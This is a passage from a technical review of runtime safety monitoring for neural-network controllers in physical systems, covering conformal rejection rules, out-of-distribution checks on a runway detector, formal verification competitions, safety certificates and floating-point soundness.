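Bortolussi and colleagues combined a predictor like those of Phan and colleagues with a learned rejection rule and called the result neural predictive monitoring. They tested it on six simulated systems: a nerve cell, a pendulum balanced on a cart, an artificial pancreas, a helicopter, a cruise controller and a set of three water tanks. For each system they labelled 20,000 states (100,000 for the helicopter), using about 70% to train a network and the rest as a calibration set. They used another 10,000 states for testing.

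The method measures how well each of the two possible labels fits a new state. A label's nonconformity score is 1 minus the network's output for that label. Its p-value is roughly the share of calibration examples whose true labels have nonconformity scores at least as high. The credibility of a prediction is the p-value of the predicted label, and its confidence is 1 minus the p-value of the other label. Suppose the network outputs 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "hazardous", and there are 6,000 calibration examples. If 120 of them have nonconformity scores above 0.03, the credibility is about 2%. If 6 have scores above 0.97, the confidence is 99.9%. The prediction is doubtful even though "hazardous" fits very badly, because 98% of the calibration examples fit their true labels better than this state fits "safe".

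A second learning step determines which combinations of confidence and credibility to reject. It calculates both values for every calibration example, leaving out that example's own score, and records whether the network classified the example correctly. A support vector classifier, an algorithm that looks for the widest gap between two groups, then draws a boundary between the combinations to accept and those to reject. Because errors are rare, the training penalises an accepted error much more than a needless rejection. With 20 errors among 6,000 examples, the balanced setting makes the penalty 299 times as large, and an engineer can raise this ratio to make the rule stricter.

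The table shows the averages over the six systems, calculated from the results for each.

| Method | Accuracy of the predictor | Errors rejected | Share of all predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal scores | 99.68% | 99.53% | 4.7% |
| Bayesian, variational inference | 98.95% | 86.2% | 5.2% |
| Bayesian, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.3% | 95.9% | 11.9% |

The conformal version rejected every error on five systems and 97.2% of errors on the helicopter. The weakest Bayesian result was 74.9%, for variational inference on the water tanks. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the difference to the layers of approximation in the Bayesian methods, and expect these methods to do better with noisy measurements. The Bayesian networks were also sensitive to their settings. When Bortolussi and colleagues added random training examples for the water tanks without adjusting the settings, the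 share of errors that the Monte Carlo version rejected fell from 96.8% to 52.6%. Adjusting the settings raised it to 96.5%.

With two classes, the conformal scores, confidence and credibility, depend only on the network's output score, apart from a random tie-break. Their advantage over the raw score must therefore come from the new scale and the learned boundary. If the network gives a wrong prediction a score as extreme as those of its best correct predictions, both conformal scores will be high and the rule will accept the prediction.

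Most of the rejected predictions were correct. On the pendulum, the rule rejected about 537 of the 10,000 predictions, of which only 45 were errors. To reduce needless rejections, Bortolussi and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model helps to choose new training examples. They drew 100,000 unlabelled states, had the oracle label only those that the rule rejected, and retrained the network and the rule with them. One round raised the conformal version's average accuracy to 99.82% and cut its rejection rates, which varied by system, from 3.46–6.75% to 0.51–4.52%. Adding the same number of random states instead brought little improvement. In the version that used variational inference, active learning raised the share of errors rejected to 91.9% and lowered the rejection rate to 2.4%. In the Monte Carlo version, it raised accuracy to 99.3% but lowered the share of errors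 rejected to 91.7%.

Active learning adds states mostly from regions where predictions are doubtful. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, 2021) states that the conformal guarantee is then lost, because the calibration set no longer matches the states met in use. This corrects what the three had written with colleagues earlier that year, when they considered the guarantee safe as long as the training and calibration sets had the same distribution. Conformal coverage still rose in the later paper's experiments, for example from 95.3% to 96.6% on a pendulum with a 95% target, but an assessor can rely on such a result only for the states tested.

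### Better predictors leave fewer errors to learn from

Bortolussi and colleagues note that a more accurate predictor makes it harder to learn a rejection rule, because the validation data contain fewer errors. The same shortage makes the rule harder to test. After active learning, the predictors for the cruise controller and the water tanks each made only 4 errors on the 10,000 test states, and the rules rejected all of them. A rule that rejects a share $d$ of errors would catch four out of four with probability $d^4$. By the same reasoning as in the zero-failure bound,

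$$d^4=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=0.05^{1/4}\approx0.47.$$

Catching four out of four errors supports only a detection rate above about 47% at 95% confidence. Catching 45 out of 45, as on the pendulum before retraining, supports a rate above about 94%, so the less accurate predictor provides stronger evidence for its rejection rule.

To support a claimed detection rate of 99%, testers need 299 errors, and the checker must reject all of them. At 4 errors per 10,000 states, testing the cruise controller would require about 750,000 labelled states. Checking them would take nearly eight days at 0.9 seconds each. This is feasible for a simulated system with an oracle, but much harder for a monitor that uses camera images that people must label.

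### Partial measurements, separate futures and changing requirements

Cairoli and colleagues extended the method to monitors that cannot measure the full state. For the pendulum, the monitor received only a noisy measurement of its energy. One version classified the measurements directly, and a two-step version first reconstructed the state with a second network. The direct version rejected 27.3% of all predictions and accepted 7 of its 155 misses. The two-step version rejected 10.0% and made fewer misses, 91, but it accepted 10 of them, three more than the direct version.

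Counting misses and false alarms separately is more informative than reporting a single detection rate. If a rejection activates the fallback, rejecting a miss can prevent an accident, but rejecting a false alarm changes nothing because the fallback would have taken over anyway. A rule that rejects most errors could therefore do little for safety if nearly all the errors it rejects are false alarms.

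More recent work replaces the yes-or-no label with a range for the robustness value, the margin by which a trajectory meets a requirement. The monitor can then treat a range that includes negative values as a reason for caution. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* addresses cases in which this range is too wide to be useful. For example, if a car at a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight on, and only going straight on would be unsafe, a single range has to cover both safe and unsafe outcomes. The method generates possible trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples. It then sorts them by manoeuvre and calibrates a separate range for each manoeuvre, so the guarantee also holds for rare ones. On four navigation and driving tasks, the separate ranges were substantially narrower than a single one. As with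 separate calibration for fog, however, the method needs enough calibration examples of every manoeuvre.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) deals with requirements that change after deployment. Its network uses camera images to estimate the robustness of a fixed set of basic conditions, such as whether a car has kept its distance over the last few seconds. Operators can combine these conditions with "and" and "or", which take the minimum and maximum of the robustness values. If every basic estimate is off by at most half a metre, so is any minimum or maximum of them. One calibration therefore covers all the combinations, and the conformal guarantee held in tests on recorded drives from Waymo, the driverless-car company. However, the requirements concern only the recent past, so the monitor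 can report that a margin has become too small but would need a separate forecast to warn of a future violation.

A p-value can also serve as the warning signal. In Feldman and colleagues' flight-test monitor, the p-value rose as the simulated aircraft approached its limit and peaked about a quarter of a second before the violation, the warning time they had designed for.

### Three checks on a runway detector

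The rejection rules above start from a prediction. A monitor can also check whether there is reason to trust the network under the current conditions and on the current inputs. Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of check on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The first checks the operating conditions. It uses position and attitude data, which would come from GPS and inertial sensors, to test whether the aircraft is inside a specified landing cone. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll angle of at most 10 degrees. These rules are explicit, so engineers can verify them. But the specification also requires clear daylight, which the check could not test because the dataset has no weather data.

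The second looks for unfamiliar inputs, which is called out-of-distribution detection. It measures four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The third looks for abnormal behaviour in the network. For each correct detection during training, it records the values in the network's last layer before the output. It then groups similar sets of values and draws the smallest possible box around each group. In use, it rejects a detection whose values fall outside every box.

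Dario and colleagues trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The first three numeric columns in the table are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Checks in use | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
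|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Abnormal behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the checks caught nearly half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they are complementary. But when the system accepted an image, the network was still wrong 17.7% of the time (last column), compared with 20.2% without any checks. The three checks together rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%, not much less. Only the check for abnormal behaviour was clearly better than chance on its own, catching 19.8% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images.

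Dario and colleagues then added brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise to the images, each at three strengths. This left the position data unchanged, so they tested only the other two checks. The table shows five of the 15 combinations.

| Corruption | Errors without checks | Errors left by input check | Images it rejected | Errors left by behaviour check | Images it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
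| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 12.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 94.7% | 21.3% | 17.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 32.6% | 17.0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 100% | 32.7% | 21.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0% | 100% | 76.9% | 13.2% |

The input check left no errors in six of the 15 combinations, but only by rejecting every image in five of them and 99.8% in the sixth. In heavy fog, the network was right on more than 70% of the images, but the check rejected almost all of them. With medium frosted blur, the check caught about 16% of the errors while rejecting 19% of the images, which is slightly worse than chance. This blur presumably leaves all four image properties within their normal ranges.

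The behaviour check did even worse on heavy noise, where it caught 6% of the errors while rejecting 13% of the images. One likely reason is that it only examines detections the network makes, so it can't catch the error when the network misses the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend removing corrupted images with the input check first, then using the behaviour check for finer decisions. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corrupted images, which should be rare. They conclude that the checks still reject too many images in normal operation for use in safety-critical systems.

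### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

These results reflect a more general problem. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), by the team that proposed safety gain and residual hazard, argues that a monitor should reject wrong predictions, and that unfamiliarity is only a rough substitute for error. A network can generalise to inputs unlike its training data and fail on inputs that closely resemble that data.

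It is also unclear how much an input must differ from the training data to count as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images for a network that recognises animals and vehicles. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. Images at the first level already differ from the training data, but rejecting them all would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

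They then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which was possible because they knew which dataset each image came from, and measured how many errors it caught. The test covered 27 combinations of familiar and unfamiliar images and two network designs. When the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had no category for, every prediction on them was wrong and the detector rejected them all. But it caught less than 93% of the errors in the median case, because the rest occurred on familiar images. For altered images and for deliberate attacks (tiny changes designed to cause errors), it caught a smaller share.

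The 93% figure also depends on what share of the test inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is 94% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on unfamiliar ones. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of the network's errors. If only 1% are unfamiliar, which may be more realistic in use, it catches 14%.

Li and colleagues argue that common detectors do not even identify unfamiliar inputs reliably. Some detectors measure how far an input's features (the values in the network's inner layers) are from those of the training data. But a network learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that did not require separating cats from dogs. When they gave it pictures of dogs, the area under the ROC curve for detecting them was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected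 from guessing. Other detectors rely on low output scores, which indicate doubt between the known categories. Across 14 networks for a large photograph collection, with thresholds set to accept 95% of the familiar images, these detectors accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

The obvious ways to make a network flag unfamiliar inputs have drawbacks. A developer can train the network to give uncertain outputs for a set of unfamiliar examples, but in a test by Li and colleagues this reduced accuracy on altered images of known objects by more than 10%. A developer can also add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which look more like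 porcupines.

A third approach trains a separate model to estimate how common each input is among the familiar ones, and rejects rare inputs. A simplified version of an example by Li and colleagues shows why this can fail. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives 1.5 and −1.5 the same score, so this approach must accept both or reject both. But 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −1.5 is 148 times as likely under the familiar curve. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs, which developers usually lack.

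Very large networks trained on varied data do better, but every network that Li and colleagues tested still made these errors. On one difficult set of images, even the largest network's features could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images, regardless of the detector.

Checks for operating conditions and unfamiliar inputs may still be worth having because they can keep the system within the range that the evidence covers. When an aircraft leaves the landing cone, the network may well be right, but nobody has evidence of how often. Dario and colleagues count rejecting its output there as needless if the network happened to be right, so a count of errors misses this benefit. An assessor should ask which purpose a check serves. A check meant to catch errors has to do so better than chance, while one meant to enforce the operating conditions has to recognise reliably when the system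 has left them.

### Assessing the rejection rule

An assessor cannot test a rejection rule on the data used to fit or adjust it. Bortolussi and colleagues tried a second layer of conformal prediction that rejects a prediction only if rejection is the sole plausible decision. With the right error level, this rejected fewer predictions on the pancreas and helicopter systems while keeping the original detection rate. But the best level differed between the two systems and had to be tuned for each, so an assessor would need fresh data to confirm the benefit. Guérin and colleagues similarly chose the threshold that best balanced precision and detection for most of the monitors they compared. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of the failures in question, so an operator could not count on the same performance.

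The test also has to include each kind of threat that the safety analysis identifies, since a rule that works for one can fail for another, as with the runway checks. Ferreira and colleagues give examples for driving: a dog crossing the road when the network has no category for dogs; familiar objects in unusual situations, such as an overturned truck; and lines that an attacker paints on the road to imitate lane markings.

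Whether the rule makes the monitor safe enough depends on how it works together with the predictor. If $e$ is the share of hazardous situations that the predictor misses and $d$ is the share of those misses that the rule rejects in time, the combined miss rate is

$$m=e(1-d).$$

Suppose the predictor misses 1% of hazardous situations. The rule then has to reject 99% of these misses to reach the required rate of 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating this takes 299 misses, all of them rejected, and collecting that many takes about 29,900 hazardous situations. Testing the predictor and the rule as a single unit takes about 30,000 hazardous situations without an accepted miss, so testing the rule separately saves almost nothing. The combined test is also simpler, because the testers do not have to establish $e$ and $d$ separately.

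Needless rejections count towards the false alarm rate if they activate the fallback. The example system allows one false alarm an hour, or fewer than 0.003% of its decisions. Bortolussi and colleagues' lowest rejection rate was 0.51%, about 180 times as high. Rejections would probably come in bursts, and many could occur during real hazards, so there could be far fewer separate false alarms than rejections. Estimating the number of false alarms requires recordings of continuous operation, because test states drawn independently do not show how long each burst lasts.

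## Proving properties of the network

Tests and calibration let an engineer infer from examples how often a network will be wrong on other inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including untried ones. A proof that every hazardous state in the set raises an alarm would rule out misses there, so nobody would need 30,000 hazardous situations to bound the miss rate. Proofs close to this exist for small networks and known physical models, but for a network that reads camera images, nobody can write down the property to prove.

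### A proof for two neurons

Most of the networks in this section use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons whose outputs it adds:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

An engineer wants to prove that $y$ is at most 1.5. This is true because $y$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which is at most 1. But there are infinitely many inputs, so the engineer cannot prove it by testing them one at a time.

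Interval analysis works with ranges instead of single values. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. $y$ could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1 at once, which is impossible because the first requires $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, while the second requires $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. Interval analysis misses this conflict because it handles each neuron separately.

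Splitting the problem into two cases restores it. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. If $x_1\le x_2$, the same holds with the neurons exchanged. These cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

### Methods for larger networks

Interval analysis is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, which replaces the set of values a layer can produce with a simpler shape that is certain to contain it, then passes this shape on to the next layer. With intervals the shape is a box. AI2, a verifier from 2018, could also use zonotopes, shapes with slanted sides that preserve some of the connections between neurons. DeepPoly, from 2019, puts each neuron's output between two linear functions. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, for instance, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is never more than $(z+1)/2$. Applying this to both neurons in the example gives

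$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1,$$

which proves the claim without any splitting, because the differences cancel. The line is exact at −1 and 1 but too high by 0.5 at 0. In a network with many layers such errors accumulate, and the final bound may be too loose to prove a true claim. It cannot prove a false one, provided that the arithmetic is exact.

Exact methods avoid the looseness by searching for a counterexample. Once the search fixes which neurons are active (have a positive input) and which output 0, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input violates the claim. With two neurons there are four combinations, and none of them allows a $y$ above 1.5. With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, made the search practical for some networks of that size by fixing a neuron's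 state only when necessary. Given enough time, an exact method either proves the claim or finds a counterexample.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes a quick bound. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem, computes a bound for each part, and keeps splitting any parts that remain undecided. It can split on the state of a neuron, as above, or on the inputs. Cutting the square of possible inputs into four quarters also proves the example, since interval analysis gives at most 1 on each. Halving every input range produces 32 parts for a network with five inputs, but far too many to check for an image with thousands of pixel values. For larger ReLU networks, verifiers therefore usually split on neurons.

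### Speed and scale in 2026

Reluplex's main test was a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs that describe the situation, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties to prove is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

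The ten properties and 45 networks make 186 problems. These originally took between seconds and days each, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed between 0.3 and 2.5 seconds on dozens of them. It proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

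In the main part of the competition α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The table shows some of its results.

| Problem | Inputs | Network parameters | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates, all states in a bounded range | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Very large image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
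| Medium-sized image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. The difficulty depends more on how many neurons can change state within the set of inputs and how complicated the network's operations are. In some problems for the largest network, only a single pixel varies, which probably leaves most neurons in a fixed state. The transformers are two thousand times smaller, but their layers multiply values together, which makes tight linear bounds harder to find.

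Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, made 94 such errors, and the winner made one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

Wrong counterexamples are easy to detect by running the network on them, but a wrong proof is exposed only if someone finds a real counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The designers of this test had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the competition could not show whether the extra proofs are valid. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Until verifiers do this, an assessor can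 at least repeat an important proof with a second, independently written verifier.

### Writing down the property for a known physical model

When a monitor receives the exact state of a system with known physics, it is clear that the network must raise an alarm in every state from which harm is reachable, that is, wherever $F^*(x)=1$ in the notation of the first section. Proving this property directly would require a description of all hazardous states, which is hard to compute.

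A certificate avoids this problem. It is a function of the state that satisfies conditions on single steps, and together these conditions guarantee safety for as long as the system runs. Take a car at distance $d$ from a wall, moving at speed $v$, with brakes that slow it at a rate $a$. The distance that would remain after an emergency stop is

$$B=d-\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If $B$ is not negative, neither is $d$, so the car has not hit the wall. Full braking keeps $B$ constant, because after $t$ seconds the distance is $d-vt+at^2/2$ and the speed is $v-at$, and putting these into the formula gives the same $B$. A car with a non-negative $B$ can therefore always stop in time. The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, with brakes that slow it by 25 feet per second every second, has a $B$ of about −428 feet. The algebra shows, without simulating any trajectories, that a monitor misses no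 collisions if it raises an alarm just before $B$ becomes negative.

Most systems have no such simple formula. For these, engineers can train a network to serve as $B$ and use a verifier to prove that it satisfies the conditions for every state in a bounded range. The competition's certificate problems are of this kind. Six of the 12 certificates were valid and the rest were not.

### Verified safety filters

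Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, prove such conditions for a safety filter. Their network computes a number $Q(x,u)$ for each state $x$ and action $u$, and the filter permits the action only if this number is not positive. Write $f(x,u)$ for the next state and $h(x)$ for a function that is positive exactly when a state is unsafe. The verifier has to prove two conditions for all states and actions:

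1. If $Q(x,u)\le 0$, then $h(x)\le 0$.
2. If $Q(x,u)\le 0$, then there is an action $u'$ with $Q(f(x,u),u')\le 0$.

The first condition means that the filter never permits an action in an unsafe state. The second means that after every permitted action there is another permitted action. The system can therefore continue indefinitely without entering an unsafe state. The verifier proves that a suitable $u'$ exists by checking a candidate output by a second network, which can also serve as the fallback.

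A filter that permits nothing satisfies both conditions, so a proof, like a conformal bound on misses, does not show that the filter is useful. Li, Hu and colleagues found this with the ordinary network they used for comparison. Whenever the verifier or a search found a counterexample, they retrained the network on it, and the set of permitted actions shrank. By the time the network passed verification, the set was empty on all four test systems. Their own design, which processes the state and the action in separate branches and multiplies the results, kept a sizeable set on all four, although the set shrank by between 10% and 33% from fine-tuning to the finished proof. On the one system where they computed the true safe set, the verified set was smaller, so the filter would sometimes intervene needlessly.

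The test systems were simple: a mass pushed along a line, a mass pushed in two dimensions, a wheeled robot and an arm with two joints. The network had 2,560 parameters and three to six inputs. The filter runs without a model of the system, but the proof requires one and assumes that $f$ predicts the next state exactly.

Training alone does not replace the proof. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners via Certified Local Stabilization*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) tested an unverified learned filter on a simulated wheeled robot following a planned path, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe. Methods of this type typically enforce the certificate's conditions only at sampled states, so the conditions can fail between them.

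In another experiment, a simulated small drone flew around an obstacle a million times and collided with it seven times. A test of 30,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of finding no collisions. The researchers also computed a region certain to contain every position the drone could reach, and it overlapped the obstacle. The overlap alone would not have proved that a collision was possible, because such regions also include positions the drone can't reach, but it immediately showed where to look for collisions.

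The networks that plan robots' movements are too large for this kind of analysis. Nath and colleagues put the limit for networks inside a control loop at a few hundred neurons. The competition included a network with 138 million parameters, but its problem concerns only one pass through the network, starting from one image. In a control loop, the output affects the next input, and the bounds become looser at each of 100 steps. For a planner with about 750 neurons, the computed region grew without limit while the actual trajectories stayed close together.

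They therefore left the large planner unverified. It proposes paths in advance, and a controller with two layers of eight neurons learns to follow them. A verifier checks whether this controller stays safe on each path from every starting state in a small region, under any disturbance up to a stated size. The robot may use only the paths that pass. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, one planner's own paths were safe in 78.5% of 126 cases when the drone followed them blindly and in 94.4% with the small controller. Every path in the verified library is safe under the stated assumptions. Preparation time ranged from under a minute to 36 minutes for one path of a drone with 12 state variables. The robot is also limited to situations for which someone has prepared paths.

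### Checking a certificate while the system runs

A proof that covers all states includes many that the system will never visit. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies only the part of a certificate that the system could reach soon. At each step, the monitor uses the present state and the limits on the controls to compute a region containing every state reachable within a set time. If the region does not touch any unsafe state, the system continues. If it does, the monitor finds where the certificate's boundary lies between the present state and the unsafe one and checks the conditions there. A ReLU network is linear on each piece of its input space where no neuron switches on or off, so checking a piece only requires solving a set of linear inequalities. The monitor then moves to neighbouring pieces until it has covered the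 boundary inside the region. If a check fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

The example is a satellite that approaches another in orbit and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Proving a certificate for all states took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the proof was unfinished after two hours. The run-time check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

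The larger network violated the certificate's conditions in some places. The monitor gave a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the conditions fail somewhere in the region ahead, but the satellite may never go there. A longer horizon gives the fallback more time but can cause more false alarms.

The guarantee also depends on timing. Suppose the fallback needs two seconds and the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds. Each check must then finish within 0.1 seconds and cover the next 2.2 seconds, because the system keeps moving while the monitor computes. Henzinger and colleagues report average times, but the guarantee holds only if every check finishes in time. They note that checks can take longer near the boundary of the certified region, where the result matters most. An assessor should therefore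 ask for the worst-case time near that boundary.

### Why proofs about camera images cover so little

Verifying a predictor that reads camera images would require proving that it raises an alarm for every image of a hazardous situation. The proof would need an exact definition of which combinations of pixel values show, for example, a pedestrian about to step into the road. Nobody has such a definition, and if one existed, the monitor could use it instead of the network.

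Verifiers instead prove robustness around a given image $x_0$, meaning that the network assigns the same class to every image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most a small number $\varepsilon$. For the vision transformers in the competition, $\varepsilon$ was 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Another set of problems covered the image changes caused by moving a camera by only a hundredth of a millimetre or turning it by only 0.00025 degrees. The fog and blur that made the runway detector fail in the previous section change an image far more than this.

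Robustness is also different from accuracy. A network that classifies every image as safe is perfectly robust but misses every hazard. If a network misses the pedestrian in one image, a proof of robustness around that image shows that it also misses the pedestrian in all the similar images the proof covers.

Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that their developers had trained to be robust. With $\varepsilon$ at 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 66.0%. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.5%, so training for robustness to larger changes considerably reduced accuracy. Certified accuracy is an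 estimate from a sample of test images and has the same limits as any other test result.

One way to state a broader property is to use a second network to produce the images. In one set of competition problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The network under test estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can then check whether the estimate is close to the true distance for every generator input in a given range. The winner settled 20 of 21 such problems and found counterexamples in 12. However, such a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so it does not apply to pictures taken through a dirty lens if the generator never produces them.

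*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines robustness proofs with a safety filter for a simulated aircraft taxiing on a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a small camera image, and an attacker may alter each pixel by a limited amount. At every step, a verifier computes all the estimates the network could have produced from the unaltered image. The filter then chooses a command that is safe even for the worst of the corresponding states. In the reported example, the filter kept the aircraft within the permitted strip during an attack that otherwise made it leave. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, well within the 0.1-second control interval.

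The proof of safety assumes that the network's estimate on an unaltered image is never wrong by more than a stated amount. Rober and colleagues suggest determining this amount by calibration after training. Calibration can support such a limit for most images from the conditions sampled, but it cannot establish it for all of them. The proof therefore covers an attacker's changes to the image, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images still has to be tested.

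### Errors in the model and in the arithmetic

A certificate, like an oracle's labels, is only as reliable as the model of the system behind it. If worn brakes slow the car by 20 feet per second every second instead of 25, it needs 538 feet to stop from 100 miles per hour. A monitor proved correct for the original figure would still wait until the car was 430 feet from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 45 miles per hour.

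The usual remedy is to prove safety for a range of models. Using 20 instead of 25 in the formula makes the certificate also hold for all stronger brakes, but the monitor then raises alarms earlier. Nath et al. and Rober et al. similarly allow for an unknown disturbance of limited size at every step. Someone still has to justify the limit with measurements. These measurements matter more when the model is itself a trained network, as in some of Nath et al.'s experiments, because the proof then applies to the learned model and not the machine.

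A smaller discrepancy comes from rounding. Most verifiers analyse the network as if it used exact arithmetic, but processors round the result of every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$, which is 1 in exact arithmetic. In the common double-precision format, with rounding downwards, a computer working from left to right gets 0, because it cannot represent $2^{53}+1$ and drops the 1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore give different outputs for the same network and input.

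Floating-point rounding can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs on which a network violates a robustness claim that an exact verifier had accepted. It also shows how to construct networks that cause a verifier based on bounds to give wrong results. These failures are especially concerning when an attacker can choose the inputs. In a monitor that reads physical sensors, rounding mostly affects states very close to the alarm threshold, where errors in the model are likely to matter more than rounding.

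One way to allow for rounding is to prove a slightly stricter limit than necessary. If rounding on the monitor's processor can change $y$ by at most 0.001, a proof that $y$ is at most 1.499 in exact arithmetic is enough for a limit of 1.5. Another way is to include rounding in the proof. The verifier PyRAT does this when it runs on ordinary processors, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for robustness. The competition's organisers now check every counterexample with one specified version of the software that runs the network, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still give different results with other software. An assessor should therefore ask whether the proof covers the processor and software that the monitor will use.

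### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

The assumptions behind a proof can fail after deployment, for example when brakes wear or water turns murky. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose monitoring these assumptions during operation. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. They verified its neural controller together with a model of the vehicle. The networks that interpret the sonar were too complex to include, so the proof assumes they are accurate to within a stated error. It also assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled and that the obstacle detector never misses an obstacle or reports one that does not exist.

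In the proposed design, a separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption currently holds. A logical formula combines these estimates into a confidence that the proof still applies. A broken assumption does not always cause an accident, so this confidence is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe. To keep the limit from being needlessly low, the formula leaves out assumptions that are irrelevant at the moment. For example, missed obstacles matter only when the detector reports no obstacle, and false reports matter only when it reports one.

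Such formulas also need checking. The one that Ruchkin and colleagues print swaps these two assumptions relative to their own explanation. A monitor built from it would ignore the possibility of a missed obstacle exactly when the detector reports a clear path.

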